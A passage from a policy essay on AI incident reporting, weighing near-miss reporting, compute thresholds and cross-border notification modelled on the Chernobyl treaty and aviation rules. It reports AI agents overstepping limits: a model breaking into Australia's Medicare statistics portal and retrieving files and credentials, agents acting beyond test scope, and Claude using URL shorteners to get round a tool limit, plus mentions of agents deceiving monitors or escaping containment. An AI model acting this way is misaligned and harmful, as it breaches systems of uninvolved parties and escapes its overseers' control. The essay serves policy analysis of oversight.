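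Two of the others would extend the duty to report to near misses and to models in training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would do the most to close the gap that Hugging Face exposed. GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must keep and to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses. The investigations depend on the data requirement, because investigators will learn little if a developer has already deleted the agents' logs.

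GovAI would start its safe harbour for early and candid reports as a pilot. It also recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone check they have carried out those plans, and that the lessons be shared with the whole industry. California requires much less. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate incidents or make sure that developers have fixed the faults.

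### The costs of reporting more

Reports of near misses could easily overwhelm the people who have to read them. In the British AISI's test of agents with internet access, 10 of 122 runs included actions beyond the scope of the test. At that rate, 100,000 similar runs would produce about 8,200 events. The test was unusually likely to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower, but a large developer runs far more than 100,000 tasks. Many of the events would be too trivial to report urgently to the federal government. Anthropic's October disclosures, for example, include Claude using web-address shorteners to get round a limit in one of its tools.

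Incidents are also hard to count. When 1,200 agents find the same message board, a company could report one incident or 1,200. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and add that there is no agreed line between a near miss and an incident.

A tiered system would reduce the load. Developers could report immediately when an agent enters an outside system, deceives its monitors or defeats a barrier meant to contain it. For lesser events, they could send monthly totals by type, with the number of runs and a few full examples. NHTSA already separates serious crashes from minor ones in this way. The number of runs would help regulators see whether a behaviour was becoming more common or the company was just testing more.

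The objection that reporting burdens companies seems weaker for the largest developers, which already keep extensive logs and investigate serious failures for their own reasons. Writing a report also costs them little compared with training a model. The burden would be greater for a small company that had to build a monitoring system from nothing. The cost to the government may matter more in practice, because reports are useful only if someone competent reads them.

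Secrecy has a stronger justification, but it also makes it harder for other developers to learn from incidents. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites its models had used, partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. California keeps reports confidential for similar reasons. But there are so few frontier developers that an anonymous summary detailed enough to be useful may still identify the company. If the state leaves out those details, other developers will not learn which safeguard failed. The state could instead send technical warnings privately to other developers as soon as an affected system is secure, and publish the details later.

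### Models and agents below the threshold

Some critics think all these laws cover the wrong systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot capture the danger of agents, which also depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices.

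Developers of open-weight models also have trouble reporting incidents, because they usually cannot see what happens when others run the models on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that build agents and those that use them. They add that New York's law gives some of these parties a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

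Computing power is a poor guide to what an agent can damage. The mail-order firm's agent could have deleted the same 40,000 records if it had run on a small model that no frontier law covers. Even the broad federal definition would not include a worm that a criminal released, because the criminal would have instructed it to spread. Governments would need ordinary cybersecurity reporting to learn of such attacks.

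Extending the frontier laws to every business that uses an agent would be a mistake, however. The laws would then cover a very large number of small firms with no safety staff, and the few reports that matter would be harder to find. A better rule would depend on what the agent has permission to do. It could require sellers of agents that can delete records, move money or send messages to outsiders to give customers a simple way to report uninstructed actions, and to pass serious or repeated cases to a public body. The mail-order firm would then need to send only one message to the seller. If ten other customers had lost their data in the same way, the seller would be the first to know and would have to tell the public body.

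## Telling other countries: nuclear accidents and AI incidents

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report some failures to the state, but their laws don't require anyone to warn a foreign government when an AI agent has entered its computers. Governments found a similar gap in nuclear safety rules after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, and within five months they agreed on a treaty to fill it.

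### The treaty after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials found that the plant was not leaking and asked Moscow what had happened. The Soviet news agency published a short statement that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Governments downwind could have used that time to test milk and tell farmers to keep cattle indoors.

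The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents on 5 May 1986. Nine days later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed a system of prompt warnings. Government experts drafted the text in about four weeks that summer. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it at a special session that ended on 26 September, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty needed the consent of only three states, so it took effect in October.

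The experts could work this fast because they had earlier guidelines to build on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had led the IAEA to study how countries should warn one another, and in January 1985 it published guidelines on which events to report and what information to exchange. The guidelines were voluntary, and they did not prompt the Soviet Union to warn other countries in April 1986. But they gave the negotiators definitions and lists that specialists had already discussed.

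The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. It covers private companies' facilities as well as the state's own. The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Every member must have a contact point available at all hours. A government may share details in confidence, and it may opt out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

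The treaty applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those in naval submarines, but it does not list nuclear weapons. Governments may report other accidents voluntarily. All five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would also report accidents involving weapons and weapons tests, though nobody can enforce these declarations.

Treating Chernobyl as an accident made agreement easier. A government that sends a notice does not admit to breaking any rule, and the treaty does not deal with compensation or punishment. The Soviet Union could therefore support the treaty without conceding that its reactor was badly designed. Any country with reactors could also imagine having to send the next warning or needing to receive it.

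The Soviet government avoided that concession for years. In August 1986, Soviet scientists described the accident in surprising detail at a meeting in Vienna but mainly blamed the operators. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, and other reactors of the same type were still running. An international panel did not shift much of the blame to the design until 1992. The treaty would not have exposed this flaw sooner, because it requires a government to explain the cause only as far as the cause bears on the radioactive release, and it allows the government to report an "assumed" cause.

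More than 130 states and organisations have joined the treaty, but the government responsible for an accident decides whether the release is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country sent a notice. The levels elsewhere in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan supplied information through the IAEA, but South Korea complained that it had not been warned before Japan released contaminated water into the sea.

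### How countries investigate an air crash together

The nuclear treaty gives affected countries information but no role in the investigation. The rules for investigating civil aviation accidents go further. They are set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's country. Each of these may appoint a representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

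Under Annex 13, the only purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Prosecutors and courts can still do so in separate proceedings. The other countries may comment on the draft report, and the lead country should publish the final version within a year if it can.

This arrangement gives rivals a reason to cooperate, since each needs access when its own aircraft crashes abroad. It also lets countries disagree publicly. Ethiopia led the investigation of the 2019 737 MAX crash, and the NTSB took part because Boeing is American. The Americans later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew. But the lead country can withhold its conclusions. A Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, and three years later China had not published a final report. These rules do not cover military aircraft.

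### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures and took actions nobody had authorised.

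At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, the model broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records. The company also listed activity on three other government websites, although some of the data involved was public.

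OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face break-in. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, show where the time went:

| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of training and tests |
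| From that record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline that runs from discovery |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A contact point staffed at all hours |

The email went to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 a.m., and staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September. The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

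Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations in New York on 23 September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the late disclosure had disappointed him. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

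Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breaches accidental, supported mandatory reporting, and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Under the nuclear treaty, too, countries need only send the data they have at the time and provide updates afterwards. If OpenAI had sent a short notice in August, it could have reported the finding about credentials later as an ordinary correction.

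On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings behind them. One recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government also announced a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models. The plans described in White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* would add risk assessments and security controls during development. The government intends to put them into law in 2027.

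Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually make a company liable for not stopping wrongdoing, even if no manager intended it. An offence of this kind could fill a gap that Fischer and Presta identify in American law, where the main hacking statute requires proof that access was intentional. That is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself. Australia may therefore accept that nobody at OpenAI intended the breach and still make such a failure a crime in future. The offence might deter carelessness, but like the threat of lawsuits, it could also discourage frank reports.

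### What a duty to notify would have changed

If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The AI agent had finished its work by then, but the security hole it had used was still there, and a criminal could have found it too. The warning would have let the agency close the hole and replace any exposed credentials about a month sooner. A duty to notify would not have prevented the breach or helped OpenAI find it.

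A notification duty copied closely from the nuclear treaty might not have covered the event. OpenAI could have argued that a few internal files and aggregate statistics were not significant for Australia's safety. A better trigger would be an agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system in another country, regardless of what the agent took, because the developer can usually confirm the entry sooner than it can measure the harm.

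A treaty between governments would also have placed the duty to notify on the United States, which could only have passed on what it knew. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Notifying Australia would therefore have required a domestic rule that developers report breakouts to the government, or a rule that they contact the affected country directly. Direct contact is faster, but a government contact point would still be useful when the developer doesn't know who runs the system its agent has entered.

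Under rules like Annex 13's, Australia could also have led an investigation, with the United States taking part, because the breach happened in Australia. But an aircraft's wreckage and recorders usually end up in the country where it crashes, whereas the model and the record of its reasoning were on OpenAI's computers. Australia would have needed a right to obtain that evidence from abroad, which American companies and officials would probably resist much more than a duty to send a notice.

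### What exists for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 items, such as the date, the system involved and the kind and severity of harm. A complete report must include seven of them. If governments collected the same items, they could compare and combine their records. The framework was still voluntary in December 2026, and it sets no deadline and obliges no government to warn another. It most resembles the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, which had little effect when they appeared but proved valuable to negotiators a year later.

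The European Union is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 (which adds large emerging economies) and the UN, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report from November 2026. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to recur. The EU had not persuaded President Trump, but it hoped for a better reception after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. That hope seems optimistic for a treaty, because Trump's administration would have to negotiate it. Congress could more easily help by passing a domestic reporting law.

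In September, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Canada, one of the 20, also wants a permanent body, an idea its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney have since promoted a "global technology stability board", and on 3 December Solomon was still urging governments to set it up quickly (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). In their November letter, The Future Society and its partners asked EU leaders to support the proposal.

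The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board cannot compel anyone, but its members agree on standards and review one another's progress. A technology board built the same way could turn the OECD's form into a working system, with contact points and an agreed deadline, but it could not make an unwilling government send a notice.

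### Whether to start with accidents

Notification is a modest request to make of rivals, because they do not have to slow their research, open their laboratories or agree on how dangerous AI is. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty even for their nuclear weapons. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to tell the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of these weapons. Each wanted to keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack.

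AI agents create a similar danger. Hugging Face called the FBI because nobody knew who was behind the break-in. If an agent entered another country's power grid during a tense period, that country's government might suspect a hostile state. A quick message from the developer's government could prevent retaliation, but the recipient might doubt it, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Logs and working contact between the two countries' technical staff would make an honest message more credible.

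A treaty limited to civilian accidents would probably leave out military AI agents, as Annex 13 leaves out military aircraft. The 1971 agreement suggests that rivals can deal with military accidents separately, but only if they are willing to admit the systems exist.

Such a treaty would also do little about risks that developers take on purpose. A country could report every incident promptly while its developers raced to build more capable models with less time for testing. OpenAI had chosen to run the Medicare model without the full safeguards of its public products, and Australia had no say in that decision. The Espoo Convention of 1991, an environmental treaty, requires a member state to consult others before approving a project, such as a nuclear power station, that is likely to do them significant environmental harm. A similar treaty for AI could require governments to ensure that tests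 of hacking ability meet agreed standards of isolation, but it would intrude much further into companies' research than a duty to report incidents afterwards.

Governments might also point to a notification treaty as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The nuclear record gives this worry some support. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their power reactors, followed only in 1994, and it relies mainly on reports and peer review. But no one can show that governments would have agreed on stricter rules sooner if they had refused the easier treaty in 1986. The 1985 guidelines are evidence against the worry, since having a weak agreement made a stronger one quicker to write. On balance, governments should accept the notification agreement if they can get it, and set a date for negotiating rules on testing.

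The nuclear treaty also has a check on dishonesty that an AI treaty would lack, because countries can detect radiation from accidents elsewhere. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, and European monitoring stations detected the unreported ruthenium release of 2017. Services Australia appears not to have noticed the intrusion until OpenAI emailed. Until countries can recognise a foreign AI agent in their own systems, they will depend on developers to look for such incidents and on governments to report them.
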